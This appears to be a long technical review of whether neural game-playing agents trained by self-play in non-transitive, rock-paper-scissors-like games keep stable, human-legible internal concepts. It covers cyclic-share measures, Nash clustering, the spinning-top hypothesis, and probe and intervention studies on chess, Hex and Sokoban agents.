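# Whether stable human-legible concepts form in games dominated by non-transitive cycles

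## Self-play, cycles and the search for concepts inside a network

In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so a player who always makes the same choice can be beaten. Game theorists call this a non-transitive cycle, a set of strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues noted in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as poker and the computer strategy game StarCraft. Cycles cause problems for self-play, a common training method in which a game-playing program practises against itself.

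An agent is a program that chooses actions and learns from the results. If an agent always practises rock-paper-scissors against its own latest version and starts by playing rock, it learns to switch to paper, which beats rock. Its opponent then plays paper too, so the agent switches to scissors, and then to rock when its opponent plays scissors. Each version beats the one before it, but after three improvements the agent is playing rock again.

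Most such agents today are neural networks, and researchers can sometimes find patterns of activity inside them that match concepts people have names for, such as the rank of a poker hand. Researchers don't yet know whether these patterns last while the agent's strategy keeps changing.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

A payoff table lists what a player earns for each pairing of strategies. Here it is for rock-paper-scissors, from the point of view of the player who chooses the row:

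| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player wins what the other loses, so one table serves for both. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard vocabulary. A pure strategy picks one action with certainty, while a mixed strategy gives each action a probability. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, a strategy is usually called a "policy", which is a rule that turns the agent's observations into probabilities over its actions.

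A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is paper, which earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per game on average, while rock earns nothing and scissors loses 1/4. Against an opponent who plays each action a third of the time, all three earn zero on average. When both players mix in thirds, neither can gain by changing strategy, so the pair of strategies is a mixed equilibrium.

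Playing the equilibrium is safe, but a learner can easily drift away from it because every action there has the same expected reward. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports a small test with REINFORCE, a basic learning rule that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The agents started exactly at the one-third mix and moved away from it in all ten runs. A stronger bonus for random play slowed the drift but did not stop it.

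### Practising against oneself and against a population

In self-play, an agent trains against its current self or copies of itself. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that this assumes a version that beats the latest one should also beat all the earlier ones. The assumption holds in transitive games, where each player has a rating and the higher-rated player wins. It fails in rock-paper-scissors when an agent moves from rock to paper to scissors, because the third version beats the second but loses to the first.

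Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, observed this in neural networks. Their agent played ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors and could recall the last three rounds. They saved 100 checkpoints, which are frozen copies of the network, during training and then played them against each other. Under plain self-play, each checkpoint tended to beat the one immediately before it and lose to the one immediately after it. Against checkpoints further back or further ahead, wins and losses alternated. The win rates come from a single training run per method, though Hernandez and colleagues describe it as representative of many.

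The usual remedy is population training, in which several agents, or an agent and its saved past versions, play one another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a version of it with rock-paper-scissors. The population starts with only rock, and paper is added because it is the best response to rock. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so scissors is added next. With all three present, the equilibrium is to play each one a third of the time, and that mixture is added last.

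In the experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, an agent that practised against its whole history improved fairly steadily, and most checkpoints beat most of their predecessors. An agent that practised only against the later half of its history beat the versions inside that window but lost to older ones just outside it. Surprisingly, the checkpoints from plain self-play were, as a group, no weaker than those from the more careful methods. Hernandez and colleagues suggest this is because the plain self-play agent, as it cycled, quickly produced a rock player, a paper player and a scissors player, and almost any strategy in the game is some mixture of those.

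So a cyclic game and a cycling learner are different things. Savcı explains in *GARIP* (2026) that plain gradient self-play circles the equilibrium while the average of its strategies over time converges. Several newer methods stop the circling by pulling the agent towards a reference strategy, such as its own running average. In Savcı's tests on five deep-learning set-ups, that pull helped only where plain self-play had cycled.

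Hidden information does not guarantee visible cycling either. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes an agent for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of enemy pieces. Across 22 checkpoints and 2,000 games per pair, later versions generally beat earlier ones. Results are more mixed in *ShuttleArena* (2026), which simulates badminton. Later checkpoints usually win, but a policy that is strong against recent opponents can still be vulnerable to an older style. A study of how cycles affect a network therefore has to check that the network's play actually cycled.

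### From changing play to changing concepts

All the results so far concern behaviour. To look inside a network, researchers record its activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an input. They often train a probe, a small model that predicts some labelled property from those activations. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, did this with a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that had learned to predict text records of more than two million simulated poker hands without being told what a pair was. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, predicted the rank of a hand correctly about 80% of the time. A slightly deeper probe was correct about 98% of the time.

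When an agent's strategy keeps changing in a cyclic game, do the internal variables that carry its concepts change with it, and can a person read them? These are separate questions. A variable might stay fixed throughout training but match no concept people have a word for, or a familiar concept might be readable at every checkpoint but encoded differently each time.

This matters to anyone who inspects one checkpoint and wants the findings to hold for the next. Suppose an engineer builds a probe that detects when a poker agent is about to bluff, but after twenty more checkpoints of training the probe no longer detects any bluffs. The agent may have stopped bluffing, or it may bluff as much as ever, with the information now in a different pattern of activations. The engineer can't tell which from the old probe alone.

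*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports something close to the second case outside games. It compares a small language model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Probes separated reasoning questions from factual-recall questions perfectly in both versions, but the direction in activation space that separated them changed. The cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.45, where 1 would mean no change and 0 a right angle. The perfect scores call for some caution because a classifier using only vocabulary did nearly as well. The change in direction is harder to dismiss, although it comes from one model and one pair of checkpoints.

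*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracks seven concepts, including refusal and sycophancy, through further training of language models. Fine-tuning on example answers shifted and compressed several of them, while reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards largely preserved them. This may well be compatible with the earlier result, though it appears to conflict with it, because one of the paper's main measures is the distance between the average activations for examples with and without the concept. That distance can stay the same even when the concept's direction rotates a long way. Neither result involves an opponent.

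### Four kinds of concept

Some concepts are probably more stable than others, because some refer to things that stay the same when the strategy changes and others refer to the strategy itself. A hand of poker involves both kinds.

A state concept, such as "I hold a pair", describes the visible or recorded situation. The rules define what counts as a pair, so it stays the same however the players' styles change.

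A belief concept is about the probability of something hidden. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gives an example from a three-player game with a deck numbered 1 to 20, in which language models see the betting so far and must say which card a particular opponent most likely holds. The answer depends on how that opponent bets. Suppose the opponent has a strong card half the time and always bets with it. If the opponent never bluffs, a bet always means a strong card. If the opponent also bets on half of the weak cards, a bet means a strong card only two times in three. The concept, the probability of a strong card, is the same in both cases, but its correct value is different. A network could keep one internal variable for that probability and learn only a new way to compute it.

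Strategy concepts describe a plan or style of play, either the agent's own or an opponent's, such as "this player bluffs rarely". Agents of comparable strength can differ in style. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) compared a reinforcement learning agent with one that used a game-theoretic method in a much simplified form of poker. Both agents bluffed, and they performed about equally well overall, but the reinforcement learning agent bluffed more conservatively and its bluffs succeeded more often.

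An evaluative concept describes how good a move or position is. Suppose the pot holds three chips, a call costs one, and the caller's hand beats only a bluff. Against an opponent who bluffs half the time, calling gains one chip on average. Against an opponent who bluffs one time in ten, it loses 0.6. So "calling is good here" is true against the first opponent and false against the second, even though the cards and the betting are identical. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) notes more generally that in poker, what is likely to follow an action depends on the particular opponent, so an agent that adapts to patterns in an opponent's play is in effect learning a separate model for each one.

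By this reasoning, state concepts should last best, and strategy and evaluative concepts should be most at risk. This prediction is based on definitions, and evidence could overturn it. For instance, an agent might drop a state concept that its current strategy doesn't use.

The classification also affects how to measure persistence. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked two concepts that concern an agent's own future behaviour, with a checkpoint every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. It trained new probes at every checkpoint because the correct labels change with the agent's behaviour. An old probe may fail on such a concept because the network represents it differently or because the correct labels have changed, so an experimenter has to relabel the data before drawing any conclusion.

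### The state of the evidence

No published study appears to have varied how cyclic a game is and measured how well concepts persist inside the agents that learn it. Researchers could do this with a family of games whose payoffs combine a rating difference with a rock-paper-scissors component. They would increase that component step by step, train the same kind of network on each game, and probe every checkpoint for the same concepts. Until someone runs this experiment, any answer has to draw on studies that each address only part of the question.

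The closest study, *Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022), compared Pong agents trained under two self-play schemes with a standard agent trained only against the game's built-in opponent. Linear probes predicted important features of the game state better from the self-play agents' activations. This suggests that varied opponents can enrich an agent's concepts of the game state. But all the agents played Pong, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of cycles from the effect of meeting more kinds of opponent.

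Other work shows what a network can represent about players who do not change. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict the joint behaviour of two simple automata that respond to each other. The network learned to represent a separate belief about the hidden state of each automaton, in separate parts of its activations. Probes fitted afresh at each checkpoint recovered these beliefs almost perfectly by step 50,000 (R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). The network also used the beliefs to make its predictions. When the experimenters swapped in a belief from a different history, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what that belief implied. This shows that a network can form readable belief concepts about interacting agents, but under very easy conditions, since the automata never learn and the network only observes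 them.

The evidence from poker is less clear, even without cycling. Kamel and colleagues also probed for a hand's chance of winning when the other players' cards are hidden, which is closer to a belief concept than hand rank is. The probe's predictions correlated with the simulated odds at only 0.59. Here too, the network learned from records of other players' hands.

Researchers have observed internal change in adapting players since the 1990s. In *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, Taiji and Ikegami gave each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma a small recurrent network as a model of its opponent. Before play settled into mutual defection, the geometrical shape of these models grew complicated and often changed chaotically. The prisoner's dilemma is neither zero-sum nor cyclic, so the result shows that models of an adapting opponent can be unstable even without cycles. Researchers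 who found drift in a cyclic game would therefore need to compare it with a non-cyclic game before attributing the drift to cycles.

The evidence on legibility is thinner. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, to study language-model agents that learn in a shared game. Some features grew steadily more active during training. The researchers then asked 32 volunteers to use descriptions of such patterns to tell which of two excerpts came from later in training. Descriptions of groups of autoencoder features helped in 7 of 12 cases. Several of the features were too subtle for people to use in the time they had, even though they tracked training well enough by quantitative measures.

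## How to tell whether cycles dominate a game

Most games fall between rock-paper-scissors, which is purely cyclic, and games that the higher-rated player always wins, which have no cycles. Testing whether cycles make a network's concepts less stable requires measuring how cyclic a game is, and the obvious measure is easy to misread.

### Splitting a payoff table

Suppose two players choose from the same strategies in a zero-sum game, and let Aᵢⱼ be what strategy i earns on average against strategy j. Then Aⱼᵢ = −Aᵢⱼ, which makes the table A antisymmetric. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of this kind is the sum of a ranking part and a cyclic part. For a finite table, the split takes only simple arithmetic:

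- The rating rᵢ is the mean of row i, counting the zero that a strategy earns against itself.
- The ranking part has the entries rᵢ − rⱼ.
- The cyclic part is the remainder, Aᵢⱼ − (rᵢ − rⱼ).

Each row of the cyclic part averages zero, so every strategy's wins and losses in that part cancel out. *The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) showed that the squared sizes of the two parts (the sums of their squared entries) add up to the squared size of the whole table, and that no other ratings would leave a smaller remainder. The cyclic share is the squared size of the cyclic part divided by that of the whole table. It is 0 when ratings explain every result and 1 when they explain nothing.

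In a zero-sum game with three strategies, suppose strategy 1 earns 0.7 against strategy 2, strategy 2 earns 0.7 against strategy 3, and strategy 3 earns 0.1 against strategy 1, so the strategies form a cycle. Their average payoffs, counting 0 for each strategy against itself, are 0.2, 0 and −0.2. If these averages are used as ratings, the differences between them predict that strategy 1 earns 0.2 against strategy 2 and 0.4 against strategy 3, and that strategy 2 earns 0.2 against strategy 3. Subtracting these predictions from the actual payoffs leaves 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The cyclic share is the sum of the squares of these remainders divided by the sum of the squares of the actual payoffs, which is 0.75/0.99, or about 76%.

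If the two large wins shrink to 0.5 and strategy 1 beats strategy 3 by 0.1, the ratings stay the same and the cyclic share is 0.27/0.51, or about 53%. More than half of the table is cyclic by this measure, yet it contains no cycle, because strategy 1 beats both others and strategy 2 beats strategy 3.

| A₁₂ | A₂₃ | A₁₃ | Ratings | Cyclic share | Is there a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 76% | Yes |
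| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 53% | No |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.27, −0.27, 0 | 49% | Yes |

The last row has the smallest share of the three and still has a cycle. A large cyclic part is not the same as a cycle, because the cyclic part depends on the margins of victory and a cycle depends only on who beats whom. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) states that a three-strategy table with a share of one third or less has no cycle. Similar algebra shows that a three-strategy table with a share above two thirds must have one. Between those values, it may or may not have a cycle.

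The cyclic share also doesn't measure how much the cycle affects results. If each of three players beats the next 51% of the time, the cyclic share is 100%, although every game is nearly a coin toss. Strang and colleagues compare this with a case where A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time, but A beats C only 51% of the time. This second case has no cycle, but its cyclic part is about 75 times as large, measured on log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning).

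### Two ways to get a misleading share

A game with no cycles can still have a nonzero cyclic share. If the better player always wins and scores 1, the cyclic share is 11% with three strategies and approaches one third as the number of strategies grows. This happens because the ratings predict larger wins over much weaker opponents, but every win scores 1.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Elo* that a game can have a perfect ranking even if its results don't add up like rating differences. They show that Elo, the rating system used in chess, can rank the wrong player first in such a game. With three players, this happens when the best player narrowly beats both of the others, while the second beats the third by a wide margin. Ranking players by their row averages in a payoff table produces the same error.

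Noise is probably the bigger problem in practice. Strang and colleagues calculated that when every pair of m players meets and the measured results are independent random errors around zero, the expected squared size of the cyclic part is 1 − 2/m of the total. For 20 equally strong checkpoints, that is 90%, even though there are no real cycles. A high cyclic share therefore means little without a comparison to the share that chance would produce from the same number of games.

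### The disc game

The usual example of a purely cyclic game with infinitely many strategies is the disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues describe. Each agent is a point in a disc, and an agent at (v₁, v₂) earns v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against an agent at (w₁, w₂). This payoff is the product of the agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first agent to the second. Each agent therefore beats everyone less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to everyone less than half a turn behind. Three agents spaced evenly around the edge form a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

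Even in a disc game, whether cycles dominate depends on which players are included. Bertrand and colleagues proved that a disc game with a finite set of players is either fully cyclic or fully ranked, setting aside borderline cases. It is cyclic if the centre of the disc lies inside the shape that the players' points enclose, and ranked if the centre lies outside. For example, three agents on the edge at 0, 120 and 240 degrees form a cycle. If they move to 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the agent at 0 degrees beats both of the others under the same rules, and the cyclic share drops from 100% to 11%.

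It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and miss a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. Similarly, an agent that appears outclassed may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has trained yet.

### Nash clustering

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) measure cycling another way, using Nash clustering. They find the mixed equilibrium of the whole table and group every strategy it plays with positive probability into one cluster. Then they delete those strategies and repeat the process with the rest until none are left. If a table has several equilibria, they choose the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly. The order of the clusters represents skill, and the size of each cluster represents the amount of cycling at that skill level.

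This method separates the worked examples that the cyclic share could not. In the 76% table, the three strategies have equilibrium probabilities of 7/15, 1/15 and 7/15, so they form a single cluster. In the 53% table, strategy 1 beats the other two and forms the first cluster, followed by strategies 2 and 3 in separate clusters. In general, an earlier cluster as a group does at least as well as a later one, though one of its members may lose to a member of the later cluster.

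However, ties can produce false positives. If ten strategies always draw with one another, the most even equilibrium gives all ten equal probability, and they form a large cluster without any cycle.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling. There are few ways to play extremely well and few ways to lose to everybody, but many ways to play moderately well, each with different strengths and weaknesses. So the top should be wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

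A game has long cycles if each player can use its opening moves to send a message of n bits while both a win and a loss are still possible. The proof constructs 2ⁿ strategies, each with its own identity number. A player using one of these strategies sends its number through its opening moves, reads the opponent's number, and looks up in a fixed table which of them is supposed to win. Both players then play to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies.

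In Go, each player can fill one half of the board, leaving the centre point empty. The order in which a player places 180 stones can encode about 1,000 bits. Black then either resigns or plays in the centre and wins, depending on which player's strategy is meant to beat the other's. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. For noughts and crosses, the same method gives 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. For rock-paper-scissors it gives zero bits, because the only move decides the game, so the method can miss cycles that exist.

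The proof is correct, but it is weak evidence about ordinary play. A strategy that uses 180 moves to encode its identity and then resigns when the proof requires it is not designed to win. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that such strategies are very weak and that people are unlikely to play them. A learning agent rewarded for winning has no obvious reason to play them either.

Their empirical test covered nine games. Eight were small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. They built agents for these from standard search programs, varying how far each agent looked ahead and which random seed it used. After removing duplicates, they had about 1,000 agents per game. For the ninth game, StarCraft II, they used results from the training league of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft agent. In all nine games, the Nash clusters were largest at intermediate skill levels.

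Games designed for study behaved differently. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several fields, the clusters kept growing as skill increased. Renaming the fields doesn't change the game, so a strong player has to play every rearrangement of an allocation equally often. Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, resembled Blotto, and the disc game didn't form a top either.

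A game's shape affects how large a population is needed for training. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated a simple learner on each table, starting with a population of the k weakest strategies. At every step, the learner replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. In almost every game, populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategies, and that size varied by game. No population was large enough in the disc game, and a population of one was enough in a game with pure Elo ratings.

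A theorem in the same paper helps explain this. If the population contains a whole Nash cluster, any strategy that beats every member must come from a higher cluster. The simulated learner only had to beat the population on average, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

### How much of the shape comes from sampling

The agents in the board-game test were not a neutral sample. Czarnecki and colleagues created 2,000 for each game, and 900 of those were trying to lose, which produces the lower end of the spinning-top shape. The narrow upper end may also be partly a product of the method. Most of the agents used their random seed only when their search could not reach the end of the game. Once a search is deep enough to solve a small game, the seed no longer affects play, so fifty copies of the agent play identically and count as one after duplicates are removed.

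An appendix to the paper gives another reason for caution. It describes random games in which each payoff is the difference in skill between two strategies plus a random term for that pairing. These games have no moves, styles or messages, but they also form a spinning top, because most of the randomly drawn skills lie near the average and cycles form where many strategies have similar skill. Czarnecki and colleagues offer this as a simple model of real games. It also makes the shape weak evidence for their explanation of it, because having many strategies of near-average skill could produce it alone.

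One of their results does not depend on sampled agents. For noughts and crosses, they applied the message argument to all strategies that search to a given depth, and the guaranteed cycle length fell rapidly as the depth increased. This supports the narrowing towards the top, at least for one very small game.

### Chess and xiangqi

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human play. They drew on more than a billion games from two online chess servers, sampling 120,000 a month from the larger one. They measured cycling by the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles. Both peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year they examined.

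Their "strategies", though, are bands of ratings. A cycle in this table means that players in one band tend to beat those in a second, who tend to beat those in a third, who tend to beat those in the first. Each band averages over many people with different styles, so the table could easily miss cycles between styles. It could also contain false cycles, because neighbouring bands are nearly equal and a little noise can reverse the result. Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the result that Elo predicts, which cannot create a cycle among the filled entries. These gaps are probably most common at extreme ratings. The peak also falls where most of the players are, so crowding could have produced it.

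Bertrand and colleagues instead compared individual players, using 4.7 million online chess games between players rated at least 2400 and players rated at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main component of the table was fully ranked. Professional StarCraft II results looked less clearly ranked, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result fits the spinning-top model, in which cycles shrink at high skill, but it covers only pairs who play each other often.

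In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the rating-band method to more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) and again found the most cycling at middle ratings. The same caveats apply, and this study used far less data.

They also tested checkpoints of a xiangqi agent trained by AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method. Three checkpoints appeared to form a cycle, with win rates of 0.62, 0.54 and 0.63. (The text misnames the last pairing, but only one pairing would complete the cycle.) Each pair played at least 100 games, and the standard error of a win rate over 100 games is about 0.05. The true win rate for the 0.54 pairing could therefore easily be 0.49, in which case there would be no cycle and the cyclic share would drop from 85% to 61%.

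At about 115,000 training steps, Li and colleagues also computed the equilibrium over a population of AlphaZero checkpoints and found nearly uniform weights. In a population from their own method, which trains against an equilibrium mixture of past agents, the latest agent had most of the weight. They interpret the contrast as evidence that their method overcomes cycling. The nearly uniform weights do show that no AlphaZero checkpoint had become clearly best. But because Li and colleagues choose the most even equilibrium available, checkpoints of about equal strength would produce the same weights as checkpoints that beat one another in cycles. The individual win rates could distinguish stagnation from cycling, given enough games per pair.

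### A game, a set of players and a skill level

Go can have a cycle that includes some of the strongest players in the world, although experts usually treat it as a game with a clear ranking of players. Cebra and Strang point to research that produced Go agents able to beat superhuman programs while losing to human amateurs. Since the superhuman programs beat the amateurs, the three groups form a cycle, which would not appear in a table of results that left out the new agents.

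The similarity of the players also matters, because very similar agents tend to have a clear ranking. Cebra and Strang study populations whose members have nearly the same traits, in games where small changes in traits cause small changes in payoff. Over a small enough range of traits, almost any smooth payoff is close to a difference in ratings. If the spread of the population halves, the squared size of the ranking part falls to about a quarter, while that of the cyclic part falls to a sixteenth or less. The exception is a population gathered around an equilibrium in the interior of the space of traits, where no small change improves an agent against its own kind. There the ranking part shrinks as fast as the cyclic part, and cycles can survive.

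This suggests that checkpoints saved close together will often seem to form a ranking even when training is moving through a large cycle. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, for instance, the cycle showed up only in matches between checkpoints saved farther apart.

"Dominated by cycles" therefore describes a game together with a set of players and a skill level. Chess between club players may be more cyclic than chess between masters, and one run of self-play may cycle through strategies in a game where another improves steadily. A study of concepts needs the table for the checkpoints whose networks the researchers probe. Those checkpoints must be far enough apart in training to reveal a cycle and play enough games to rule out one that appears by chance.

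## What counts as a human-legible concept in a game-playing agent

A concept in a game can be simple, such as whether a chess player still has both bishops, or require judgement, such as how safe a king is. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) treats both kinds as functions that take a position and return a number. The bishop function returns 1 or 0, and the king-safety function returns a score. These functions exist whether or not any network has learned them. A network has a concept if it represents the function's values internally and uses them to choose its moves.

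The function for a belief concept, or for a concept about an agent's own plans, needs more than the position as input, because the correct value also depends on how the players behave.

To show that an agent has a human-legible concept, researchers need evidence for three separate claims:

- The concept is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover its value from the network's activations.
- The network uses it, so changing the representation changes the agent's behaviour in the way the concept predicts.
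- The concept is legible, meaning that a person can say what it is or apply it correctly to new situations.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) warns that people easily confuse decoding a concept from a system with the system's use of that concept. Researchers attach a probe from outside, and the agent plays the same moves with or without it. Legibility also depends on the person, since a grandmaster may be able to apply a concept that a beginner can't.

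### How a linear probe works

McGrath and colleagues' chess study shows the usual procedure:

1. Choose a concept and label many positions with its value. They took positions from 100,000 human games and computed the labels automatically.
2. Show each position to the network and record the activations at one layer. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, each with 16,384 activations.
3. Fit a weighted sum of the activations, w·z + b, to the labels. Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The fit minimises the average squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero.
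4. Test the probe on positions it has not seen. The score, r², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.
5. Repeat with a new probe for every layer and checkpoint.

For yes-or-no concepts, the probe outputs a probability instead, and the score is rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and perfect accuracy earns 1.

### Controls

A high probe score is hard to interpret by itself. If a concept is a function of the chess position, the input already contains all the information needed to compute it, and the network can only make that information easier to read. The first control is therefore to train the same kind of probe on the raw input. In AlphaZero, a probe can read the number of pieces each player has from the input and from every layer, even before the network is trained, so a high score for that concept is not evidence that the network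 learned it.

A second control uses an untrained network. Even random weights turn the input into thousands of new combinations, and a probe might find a useful one by luck. *A Model of Understanding* describes probes on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on records of Othello games. Small non-linear probes identified the contents of each square with an error rate of about 2%, while similar probes on a randomly initialised network failed.

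Training a probe on shuffled or random labels tests whether it could fit anything at all. McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict random numbers. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, kept the labels but scrambled the board, moving every cell to a fixed random place. The scrambled boards carry the same information, but their shapes mean nothing in the game. Selectivity is the difference in probe accuracy between real and scrambled boards. For some patterns near the edge of the board, the probes also did well on the scrambled boards, so high accuracy on the real boards was weak evidence of a learned concept.

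The last control is to keep the probe small, because a large one could learn to compute the concept by itself. But a small probe can miss information that the network contains. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that marks a threatened queen on whichever square the queen occupies. A probe with few non-zero weights may use only the squares where queens are most often in danger, and so miss threats elsewhere.

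### What AlphaZero represents about chess

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero, which was trained without human games, for about 200 concepts. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores positions on features such as material, mobility and king safety.

Probes for Stockfish's overall score did poorly early in training and began to improve after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. Probes for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps. A probe could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, so the network represents some of what the opponent might do next. A second training run gave very similar results.

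The reconstruction was incomplete, though. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to decode at any layer. Others, including threats, were easier to decode from early layers than from late ones. The network may use that information and then discard it, or it may re-encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's predictions of Stockfish's score were furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring function can leave out a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search does not do this, so its network's evaluation has to include the capture. That evaluation is probably a slightly different concept from Stockfish's, and a better probe would not remove the difference.

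### Unfamiliar starting positions

A probe might also succeed by detecting something that tends to accompany the concept. Chess960 can be used to check for this. It randomises the starting positions of the back-rank pieces, so memorised openings are useless, but its rules and strategic ideas are mostly those of ordinary chess.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) uses Chess960 to test a transformer that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts. The researchers trained three kinds of probe on standard chess positions and tested them on the Chess960 positions.

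Accuracy fell for every concept and every kind of probe. The paper's summary reports a drop of 10–20%, but its detailed results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6. The most accurate kind of probe still scored 71% to 77% on Chess960.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. They may be right, but the low accuracy on Chess960 could also come from the probes, which, like the network, were trained only on standard positions. New probes trained on Chess960 alone were often even less accurate, but this is weak evidence because there were only 40 positions per concept. The study also reports no control with the raw input or an untrained network.

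Those controls matter for its other main finding, that probe accuracy was highest in the early layers and fell to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift from human concepts towards alien ones. But early layers are close to the input, so a probe may be able to detect a concept there after little processing by the network. The later decline could be the same kind of re-encoding that McGrath and colleagues suggest for threats.

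### Does the agent use the concept?

Lovering and colleagues paired probes with behavioural tests to study an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One of the nine concepts they tested was the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can still connect the pieces by filling the other.

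For each concept that helps a player connect, researchers built boards on which the agent would win if it used the concept correctly and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, the agent could use all of these concepts to win. It did worse with "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. It still filled dead cells in about a quarter of the tests, and probes decoded the dead-cell concepts less well too. The agent may recognize dead cells and fill them anyway, because training rewards it for winning but not for winning quickly, so it can waste a move when it is already winning.

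The agent's play improved before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search, which looks ahead through possible moves, finds the right move first, and the network later learns to imitate it. Good play by the whole agent is therefore not enough to show that its network has the concept. They did not test whether a mistake in the representation leads to a mistake in play.

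*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* ran a test of this kind in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its two concepts are the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, if it ever does, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. The probes had only 160 weights each, and they far outperformed probes on the raw board.

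The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. To change its plan, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction of movement to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

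| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence of use, because the interventions made the agent carry out a specific plan worse than its own. However, the random probes used for comparison often worked too, though their success rates varied greatly. They may have worked because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent leave it.

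### Can people name it or learn it?

For a name to fit a feature inside a network, the feature should be active whenever the name applies (measured by recall) and only then (measured by precision). In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured both for features of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess network. They extracted the features with tools similar to sparse autoencoders and wrote a rule to check each name.

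| Name of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Square the predicted move goes to | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
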